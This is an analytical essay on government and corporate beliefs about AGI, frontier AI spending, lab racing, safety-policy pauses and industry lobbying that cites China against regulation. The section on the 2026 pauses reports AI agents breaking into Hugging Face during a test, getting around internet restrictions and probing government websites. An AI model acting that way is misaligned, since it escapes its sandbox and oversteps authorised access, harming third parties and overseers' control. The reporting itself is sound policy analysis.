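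The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission went furthest, calling in 2024 for a Manhattan Project for AGI. An official who believed in a fast takeoff and wanted America to get there first would propose roughly this, but the Commission can only make recommendations. The White House used the same comparison for a broader scientific program. In the order creating the Genesis Mission (Federal Register, 2025), it called the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission is meant to speed up science in general by training AI models on the government's scientific data and building agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Someone could support that whether they expected AGI next year or never.

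By then the administration had changed. In the spring of 2026, Transformer quoted Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", said winning the race means the world runs on American technology instead of China's.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 follows the same reasoning. Its first line puts the United States in a race for "global dominance", but the route it proposes is wide adoption of American technology. It sets out nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure at home and lead in diplomacy and security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). In the same month Trump ordered officials to promote exports of "full-stack" American AI, meaning the whole set of technologies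 from the hardware up. If victory consists of market share, a lab's lead of three months matters about as much as a phone maker's. (On this view, selling chips to China also looks a lot less dangerous.)

In his June essay, Amodei attacked this view as a "common instinct" to treat new technologies as instruments of trade policy and to spread one's own technology stack around the world. He wrote that AI was much more profound, like nuclear weapons but potentially more so. He didn't name the administration, but the phrase about the technology stack is close to Sacks's own, which makes this one of the clearest disagreements on public record between a lab and a government.

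Officials can gain from predicting slow AI progress, as executives can from predicting fast progress. An adviser who wants light regulation has a motive to say that AGI is far off, and Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against AI regulation. Officials also have access to secret assessments, which may be more alarming than their public statements. But if Krishnan had privately expected AGI, he could have avoided the subject. Instead he said that events had proved the believers wrong, which he had little reason to do unless he meant it.

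In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. It directed agencies to prioritise defending military and civilian government systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step towards a greater role for government. He argued that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had already shown that frontier AI was a serious cyber risk. Officials could therefore support the order because of what AI could already do, without holding any view on takeoff.

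### A new word for AI

In September 2026 the administration began to sound much more like the labs. On September 22 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he ordered the executive branch to adopt the term. It also appeared in the names of a voluntary accord with technology companies, a dialogue with China and a new federal task force.

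Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that the word "superintelligence" already had a meaning. In AI research it usually refers to systems far more capable than people, the supposed end point of a takeoff. The president's order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, instead gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. As of the evening of 29 September, the order's term therefore covers everything already defined as AI, including fairly simple software. The order praises the "rapidly advancing capabilities" of these systems, but it doesn't predict when they will surpass people or mention AI that improves itself.

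Nobody seems to have taken the new vocabulary literally. That reading would reverse the belief gap, because the United States government would hold that superintelligence was already here while OpenAI still hoped that AI would do part of its research by 2028. Hindustan Times says the change is meant to improve the technology's image, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) gives the same motive and adds that voters had made their dislike of AI clear in the midterm elections.

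The order asked for a new legal definition within 60 days, by 28 November, to reflect what the systems can do. A serious proposal might have shown what officials expected, but no report of one seems to have appeared. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reported that Trump attacked a Fox News host that Saturday for saying "artificial intelligence" and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make his preferred term mandatory.

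Some politicians use "superintelligence" in its older sense, to mean one type of AI, whereas the president's definition covers all AI. The day after Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). They apparently take the labs' forecasts seriously but draw the opposite conclusion from the one the Commission drew in 2024. Officials who come to share the labs' expectations can therefore want either to stop the race or to win it.

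The task force itself is better evidence of a change than its name is. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. This sounds more like a race with a finish line than anything Sacks, his predecessor as AI czar, said about technology stacks. But Clayton didn't say what America had to be first at, or by when. The task force's charter covers breaches, hacks and incident reporting, which were already problems in 2026. The group must also consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

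Trump has said that AI may be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. This comparison is about size rather than speed, since the Industrial Revolution took most of a century. The administration paid more attention to AI that autumn, and a national security official now led its work. The task force's report, due within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027, may make clearer whether the administration also expected faster progress.

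### Beijing's plans and China's believers

China's State Council issued the AI+ Initiative in August 2025 to spread the use of AI throughout the economy. According to Brookings, the initiative supports the use of AI in scientific research, manufacturing, education and health care. Transformer compares it to Internet+, a plan from 2015, and says its most urgent purposes are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems.

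Unlike AI+, the 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions AGI. In Transformer's translation, China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The phrase gives no date or preferred method, and "explore" suggests the government isn't ready to commit. It may also not refer to what Altman and Amodei mean by AGI. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that outthinks people. China's main planning agency has likewise compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

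This caution is long-standing. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI could do for its goals five years ahead. He thought the AI+ plan closely matched how the Party had imagined AI six years earlier. If he is right, neither ChatGPT nor DeepSeek's success changed the state's basic view of AI.

Some Chinese executives are more ambitious, notably Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, but Brookings treats them as exceptions. Their ambition to build AGI also doesn't show when they expect it to arrive. China may still have its own belief gap between a few company heads and the planners, but there is much less evidence for measuring it than in the American case.

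Chinese scientists also disagree about what AGI would require. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both argue that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. That probably implies a slower takeoff, because manufacturing robots takes longer than copying a program, which a lab can do thousands of times in an afternoon.

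Beijing's plans are imperfect evidence of its beliefs for other reasons too. China has fewer advanced chips and less capital than the United States, so relying entirely on scale would make little sense for its labs, as Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI told Transformer. A government that thought AGI was near but lacked the resources to race for it might publish much the same plans as one that had given AGI little thought. It might also keep its real view secret. And the March 2026 five-year plan predates that summer's models and incidents, so it can't reflect anything Chinese leaders learned from them.

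### Where the gap is widest

The comparison below is with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders have given the clearest dates.

| Officials | Period | Gap between them and these labs |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Biden officials | From ChatGPT to January 2025 | Probably small, on second-hand evidence |
| US–China Commission | 2024 | Apparently small, but it only advises Congress |
| Sacks and Krishnan | 2025 to spring 2026 | Wide, in their own words |
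| Trump and Clayton | From September 2026 | Unclear, because they stress the stakes and give no dates |
| Chinese planners | August 2025 to March 2026 | Wide in published plans, unknown in private |

In Washington, the gap opened in January 2025, when one group of officials replaced another, so it is not a permanent difference between companies and states. The change is also a useful test of why the labs were racing. If they had been racing because officials believed in AGI, they should have slowed down when the sceptics arrived.

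The White House's sceptical advisers had expectations for AI's near future that were closer to those of China's planners than to Anthropic's, although Anthropic shared the advisers' wish to beat China. In 2025 both governments published plans to spread AI widely, the US mainly through exports and China mainly through its own industries. Each government wanted its country to lead, but neither plan made AGI the goal.

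## Who pays for frontier AI and what sets its pace

American AI companies didn't slow down after AGI sceptics entered the White House in January 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent $496.7 billion on data centres and other fixed assets, 93% more than in the same months of 2025, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on a Turkish finance site. So officials' belief in AGI probably wasn't why the companies were racing. The change of officials only partly tests this, though, because the new ones still wanted America to win and were keen to help companies build.

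### Private money and federal contracts

The four firms' planned capital expenditure for 2026 grew from a little over $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Capital expenditure is spending on things that last, such as buildings and chips. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the four, but both rent computing power from some of them.

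The federal government spends far less. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counted 1,743 new federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of their potential value.

| | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by four firms (Fitzgerald) | $720–740 billion | 2026, planned | Buildings, chips and equipment for AI and other uses |
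| Federal AI contracts, obligated (Denford and colleagues) | $7.2 billion | September 2023 to March 2026 | Money the government has committed so far |
| The same contracts, potential value (Denford and colleagues) | $91.8 billion | Life of the contracts | The most the government could end up paying |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The contracts cover about two and a half years, so $7.2 billion is roughly $3 billion a year. The corporate figure includes data centres for ordinary cloud customers and plenty of other equipment that won't be used to train frontier models. The federal figure leaves out contracts that involve AI but don't mention it in their descriptions, and presumably secret ones too. A firm's capital spending also buys assets it will own, whereas an agency is often buying a service, sometimes from a contractor such as Palantir rather than a lab.

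Estimates of federal AI spending depend heavily on how it is counted. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* found $5.6 billion of federal AI obligations over three fiscal years. Denford and colleagues had found only $675 million for January 2022 to September 2023, within that period. Even if the true figure were ten times their $3 billion a year, it would be only about 4% of what four companies planned to spend in 2026. The full potential value of the contracts would cover less than seven weeks of that spending.

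To judge what drives the race, it helps to ask whether investors would replace the federal money if it disappeared. They could do so easily. In October Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity, and that one revision was larger than a year of federal AI contracts. Anthropic's experience points the same way. Early in 2026 the defense secretary labelled the company a supply chain risk, which effectively ended its work for the whole federal government, according to Denford and colleagues. It still released three flagship models between April and June, as a table by the research group Epoch AI shows. (Anthropic had probably started work on those models before the dispute, so a longer period would be a better test.)

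Private investors have much more power over the pace than federal buyers do. In the first nine months of 2026, the four firms' capital spending used up nearly all of the $498 billion in cash from their operations, and Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares. The four firms and Oracle also issued $218 billion of bonds in that period, according to the Italian report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* from LaC News24. It cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre builders could spend $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would earn in cash.

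Shareholders have noticed the firms' spending. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Disappointing search revenue was part of the reason. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, but the company kept its plan to spend about $220 billion. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply, which suggests the firms are building partly to meet existing demand and not only to reach AGI first.

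If investors lost patience and Washington let AI spending fall, that would show that the government was never the main driver of the race. If Washington instead stepped in with public money because it feared China, the race would become much more state-driven than it was in 2026.

### Permits, power and chips

Governments give AI companies more than contracts. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists subsidies, research grants to universities, protection from antitrust cases, and priority access to chips, energy and public computing power. Most of this help wouldn't appear in a count of AI contracts.

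The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip manufacturing in the United States. The government has since taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* treats this as a sign that Washington now likes to pick winning firms. This money goes to chipmakers rather than AI labs, and chip factories take years to build, so the subsidies probably had little effect on how fast models improved in 2026.

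Land, power and permits can matter sooner. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, that told agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available for them. The AI Action Plan also called for stronger power grids. A permit costs the government almost nothing, but a company can't build on a site without one. Microsoft's late deliveries suggest that cash isn't always the bottleneck. Where the bottleneck is buildings or electricity, a faster permit could speed up AI far more than comparing budgets would suggest.

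It's harder to say how much of this help depends on the rivalry with China. The Trump administration cites the rivalry to justify it, but governments also want data centres for jobs and tax revenue, and would presumably keep trying to attract them if tensions eased. Many of the approvals come from local bodies, as Denford and colleagues note, and those bodies aren't competing with China.

### Seventeen new leaders

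Money shows who could sustain the race, but it doesn't explain why the companies move so fast. One possible reason is that they react to each other. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026. Half of them held the top score for about seven weeks or less. All of these leaders were American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI.

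The 17 leaders are individual models, so some replaced a model from the same lab, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini and GPT-5 overtook o3-pro. By Epoch's dates and scores, OpenAI led for nearly all of the year to June 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days from 18 November 2025. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenAI's best earlier score, but OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day, scored 0.3 points higher. Epoch counts even a tiny difference as a change of leader, and says several leads would last somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant differences.

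Frequent changes of leader don't prove that labs speed up in response to each other. If four labs each released a model every six months, on schedules they fixed years ago, and each new model beat everything before it, there would be eight releases a year and a new leader about every six and a half weeks, even though no lab was reacting to another. The labs also buy similar chips and read the same papers, so an advance that helps one often helps the others at about the same time.

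Two launches on the same day suggest that the labs watch each other, though they could be a coincidence. No lab can train a frontier model in a day, so at most OpenAI or Anthropic had a model nearly ready and chose its release date with the other in mind. That would bring the release forward by days or weeks without necessarily speeding up the research. It could still shorten the safety tests before the release, which is how racing does harm in the race models. Better evidence that one lab's actions cause another's would be a lab cutting its tests short after a rival's announcement or, as Anthropic has done, changing its own rules and giving its rivals as the reason.

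### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier safety policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic wrote that a "collective action problem" drove the change. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe.

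The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally", and promised to follow them only where it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that is far ahead can pause and still be in front when it restarts. The version of the policy that Anthropic adopted in July still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

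OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 had a similar clause, which allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

This closely resembles the worked example of delay, in which the firm refused to slow down alone but would have accepted a joint delay. It is better evidence than the changes of leader because Anthropic gives competition as its reason. The company also refers to "other AI developers" without singling out China. Ending the rivalry between the two governments might remove the pressure from Chinese labs, but Anthropic would still compete with OpenAI and Google.

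Still, Anthropic may have had other reasons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A company that found its promise too burdensome could also blame its competitors. And the promise was never as firm as it sounded, since Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by a person who pushed for the new version.

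Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so the policy is evidence of how the company expected competition to affect it, not evidence that competition had prevented a planned pause.

### The pauses of 2026

Six months later both companies did pause some of their work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments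 for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions on the 20th, the company paused other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

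These pauses fit poorly with a simple version of the lab-driven account, in which no lab dares to stop while its rivals keep going. They also fit poorly with the state-driven account, because the companies presented them as their own decisions. Fear of the US government may have played some part. The Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the September pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

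Competition from rivals may have influenced how long the August pauses lasted. OpenAI could stop for two weeks without much danger of falling behind, because a typical leader stayed at the top of Epoch's index for more than three times as long. But two weeks might also have been enough to fix the problem. In September OpenAI set no end date for its pause, saying it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A company that cared only about its lead would be unlikely to have chosen an open-ended pause.

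Nobody clearly gained from the August pause. In early September the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same top score of 53, in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. By the end of the month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. But Anthropic launched it on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, so that pause can't have helped Anthropic build it. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could have hurt OpenAI more, because it left Opus 5.5 with one fewer competitor.

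In the worked example, delaying alone added little safety because rivals carried on. But when a lab's own agents are breaking into other people's computers, the lab can stop them without its rivals' help, and it will take most of the blame if it doesn't. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weak evidence that a lab would slow down alone for a danger that its rivals were also creating.

### Money and control in China

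Chinese companies have much less to spend. American companies spent an estimated $471 billion on AI from 2013 to 2024 and Chinese companies $119 billion, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026). The gap has probably widened since then, because American spending boomed in 2025 and 2026. CSIS calculates that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi had a combined market value of $1.22 trillion in January 2026, about 27% of Nvidia's. Some of the money behind Chinese companies is American. CSIS counts 286 of them on US stock exchanges, including Alibaba and Baidu.

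Brookings concludes that export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese firms to match American ones on computing power alone. That is one reason they compete on efficiency. Moonshot AI, for example, trains a model to work with less precise numbers, which take up less memory.

The Chinese government plays a larger part in funding AI than Washington does, but it usually subsidises whole industries instead of single companies, and 80% of the competition for its support is local, according to CSIS. Many firms then compete for the same customers, and profits fall. This approach is quite unlike a Manhattan Project and fits Transformer's observation that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power.

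Al Majalla cites reports that China was preparing a five-year, $295 billion programme to expand its AI and data-centre infrastructure, with state-backed and state-owned bodies doing much of the financing and building. At $59 billion a year, the programme would equal about 8% of the four American firms' planned spending for 2026. It would be about six times what Chinese companies spent in an average year from 2013 to 2024, though they were surely spending more than that by 2026. If the programme goes ahead, the state could become one of the main funders of computing power in China, whereas private companies pay for most of it in America.

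More state-funded data centres wouldn't necessarily mean that the Chinese state is racing to AGI, because under the AI+ Initiative the computing power could go to factories, hospitals and hundreds of software firms. Such a race would be more likely if Beijing reserved most of the computing power for one or two labs.

The Chinese government has also invested heavily in chips, starting the third phase of its national chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (then about $47 billion), in the same range as the American chip subsidies. Its limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 show that it will protect this investment even when Chinese labs would benefit from the foreign chips. According to Al Majalla, Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials were considering restricting foreigners' access to some advanced Chinese AI. If they did, Chinese labs would lose customers abroad. So Beijing has real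 power over its labs, but using it in these two ways would slow them down in the short run.

### A study that puts the state first

By contrast, in the academic study *Pathways to Technological Hegemony*, Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra find that government investment and military integration are "the most decisive factors for achieving leadership in the AI race", according to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*. They argue that companies such as Google and OpenAI have limited impact without state resources and military uses for their technology.

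The study uses Qualitative Comparative Analysis, a method that looks for conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. The researchers rated the United States and China yes or no on regulatory policy, government investment, private sector dynamism, military integration and dependence on foreign chips. They tested which conditions were necessary or sufficient for reaching the "technological frontier". A condition is necessary if every country at the frontier has it, and sufficient if every country that has it is at the frontier.

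This test is very easy to pass because it covers only two countries, both of them leaders. Any factor they share counts as necessary, so a large population would count too, and any factor they don't share is ruled out. Dependence on foreign chips was ruled out because the researchers classed the United States as dependent and China as less so. They also found that private sector dynamism wasn't essential, which presumably means they judged that one of the countries, most likely China, lacked it. That would be odd, since China is home to DeepSeek and Alibaba. The study also can't show that heavy investment through the state and military is enough, because it includes no country that invested this way but still fell behind.

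Yes-or-no answers also leave out the amounts spent. Washington's few billion dollars a year, Beijing's much larger programmes and hundreds of billions in private capital can all count as the same yes. The researchers do look at results over time, noting that the American lead on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers, fell from about 9% in early 2024 to under 2% a year later. They attribute this partly to Chinese state coordination that helped firms get around US chip controls, but more efficient training methods and distillation could have had the same effect.

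Inkstick reports that the researchers acknowledge future work should cover more countries and look at commercial and scientific as well as military leadership. They could still be right that state money helped both countries reach the frontier, since governments paid for much of the university research and early computing that AI companies built on. But the study measured which countries lead, not how fast their models improve or whether that speed would change if the state withdrew its money.

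## How companies cite China when they argue against regulation

In 2026, American labs could manage without much federal money, but they still needed lawmakers to leave them free to build AI. For years, technology companies have used the fear of falling behind China to support quite different requests in testimony, letters and advertisements.

### The main study

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, is the main study of this lobbying and covers 2017 to 2025. Liu also wrote Transformer's article on how Silicon Valley sold Washington on the AI race, drawing much of it from the then-forthcoming paper.

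Liu's article traces the China argument through newspaper advertisements, white papers, congressional hearings and company submissions, and finds companies using it to support export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu accepts that some people who make the argument are sincere, while others want government contracts, looser rules or returns on their investments. Liu collects examples but doesn't count how often the same companies lobbied without mentioning China, so the article can't show how large a part China plays in their lobbying overall.

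Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), appears in Liu's article. It also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu discloses these ties, as well as Hashim's role as Transformer's editor. A foundation concerned about catastrophic risks would probably favour the safety rules that companies in the article opposed, so the choice of examples may favour that side. Most of the quotations, however, come from public statements that anyone can check.

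### From a sales pitch to Senate testimony

The earliest example is from 2017, when Altman reportedly asked for billions in government money to match a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* reports that when intelligence officials pressed him for a source, he replied "I've heard things". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. Both accounts retell the same New Yorker article, so they don't confirm each other. Altman may have been exaggerating China's real 2017 plan, but that was a public plan with a 2030 target, not a secret crash programme to build AGI.

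In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. According to Transformer, he argued that if Washington restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who worked under different rules. Two years earlier, he had tried to win over the Chinese government, including by jogging around Tiananmen Square.

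The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, lists three more proposals that the argument was used against: a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. None of them was about AGI. AI Now argues that the race framing merges economic goals with national security, so a demand for accountability looks like a threat to the country instead of a cost to a company.

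AI Now also argues that companies had mainly used the framing to resist rules, but that in what it calls the "AI arms race 2.0" the framing also served to justify subsidies, direct investment and export controls. Although OpenAI calls American leadership in AI a matter of national security, AI Now says the company threatened to move its business elsewhere if the government didn't support it enough.

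Defence contractors were also asking for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022. But the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI, so the lobbying may not have caused the spending.

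China can also appear in these debates as a country with too much regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes a witness who agreed that "something needs to be done" but warned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Zuckerberg cited China's looser rules as a reason to be cautious about regulating, while this witness cited its stricter ones. Both could be right, since Beijing might be lax about facial recognition and strict about other things. But if the argument for caution works whether China regulates too little or too much, it doesn't depend heavily on what China does.

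### The campaign against SB 1047

In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which Transformer describes as the first American proposal to require safety testing of powerful models before release. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to reduce the risk of catastrophes such as biological attacks, and barred them from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of causing one.

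The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, to warn that California's AI regulation bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI development" and to give voters a form letter to send to their representatives. The startup investor Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, called this claim "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Both investors presented themselves as defenders of small companies, but both owned stakes in OpenAI.

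The firm relied much less on China when it wrote to Wiener himself. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) listed seven objections at the start of its letter, on topics such as startups, criminal penalties, vague wording and the treatment of open-source models. None of them mentioned China. The firm also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states and duplicated existing laws against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It cited China in the introduction as a reason this was the worst time for new burdens, and again as one of the places where California's developers might go.

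That last point is weak because the firm claimed in the same letter that developers could avoid the bill by moving to another state. If so, California would lose jobs to Texas, but those developers would stay in the United States.

OpenAI joined the opposition to SB 1047 on 21 August. It wrote to Wiener that it supported federal regulation that "ensures that the U.S. maintains its lead in AI development" (OpenAI, 2024). Its chief strategy officer argued that only a clear federal framework would help the country keep its advantage over rivals such as China (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Wiener replied that the company hadn't criticised a single provision of the bill, which he described as asking labs to formalise safety evaluations they had already promised (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB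 1047*, 2024). He also had support from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, so at least some people with careers in national security didn't think the bill endangered it.

### OpenAI's list of requests

The Trump administration invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan in early 2025. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Lehane (2025), submitted the company's 15-page response. It refers to China more than 30 times, nearly always as the "PRC" or the "CCP", and uses the word "China" only three times. Lehane opened by describing an American industry approaching AGI and a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", then asked for help in five areas.

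The first was preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. Lehane counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and argued that the burden on American companies would benefit China. He proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would give the government access to their models and receive protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. He gave SB 1047 as an example.

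On copyright, Lehane wanted the government to protect AI companies' freedom to train on copyrighted work without permission under the fair use doctrine. If Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones lost fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". This assumes that losing fair use would mean losing the data. American companies could still buy licences, so they would often lose money rather than data, although small developers might be unable to afford them and some owners might refuse to sell.

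For infrastructure, Lehane requested tax credits, loans, government guarantees and exemptions from environmental review, possibly including "a national security waiver". He argued that investment America didn't attract would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party. In another submission that October, OpenAI (2025) called electricity "a strategic asset" on which America's AI advantage depended.

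The other two areas were export policy and the government's own use of AI. Transformer says that OpenAI invoked China in every policy proposal. OpenAI did so in all five areas, but not in every request within them. For example, Lehane did not mention China when he asked for college savings plans to cover training for electricians.

### What Anthropic and Google asked for

Anthropic and Google also appealed to the rivalry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Anthropic on China's "efforts to build powerful dual-use AI systems" and Google on a "global AI competition" whose outcome would be determined by policy decisions. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, reports that the three companies drew rather different conclusions. A dash in the table means Meyer reports no request.

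| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Override them with a voluntary federal partnership | Override them with a national framework | – |
| Government testing of models | Voluntary, in return for benefits | In-depth tests only by a company's home government | Strong roles for two federal bodies that evaluate security |
| Copyright | Protect fair use for training | "Balanced" copyright laws | – |
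| Electricity | Faster permits for transmission lines | Faster permits for transmission lines | Faster permits, and 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027 |

All three companies wanted more power lines, which would serve their own interests and was consistent with their warnings about China. They differed most over government testing. Anthropic used the rivalry to argue for a stronger government role, so a company that cites China isn't necessarily arguing for deregulation. Google didn't object to federal rules as long as they covered particular uses of AI and didn't hold developers responsible for other people's misuse.

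OpenAI's position changed the most. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later, as the AI Now Institute points out, his company was lobbying against a safety provision. In August 2024 OpenAI still told California state senator Scott Wiener that it supported federal regulation. By March 2025 it wanted a voluntary arrangement, similar to commitments it had already made under Biden, and protection from state regulation. OpenAI cited America's lead or competition with China for both positions, so those arguments explain little about why it moved from one to the other. It may have given up on a law that the new administration was unlikely to support.

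### Advertisements and elections

Companies have also taken the argument to voters. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 saying that the United States was in an AI race with China, according to Transformer. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, wanted to prevent "a patchwork of uncoordinated state laws", which he said would give China a chance to surge ahead.

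Kelly later went further, after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI. Kelly claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and he said that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it" by calling for more regulation. Evidence about a rule's likely effects can answer the usual China argument, that the rule will have bad consequences, but not Kelly's argument, which cast doubt on the people who proposed the rule.

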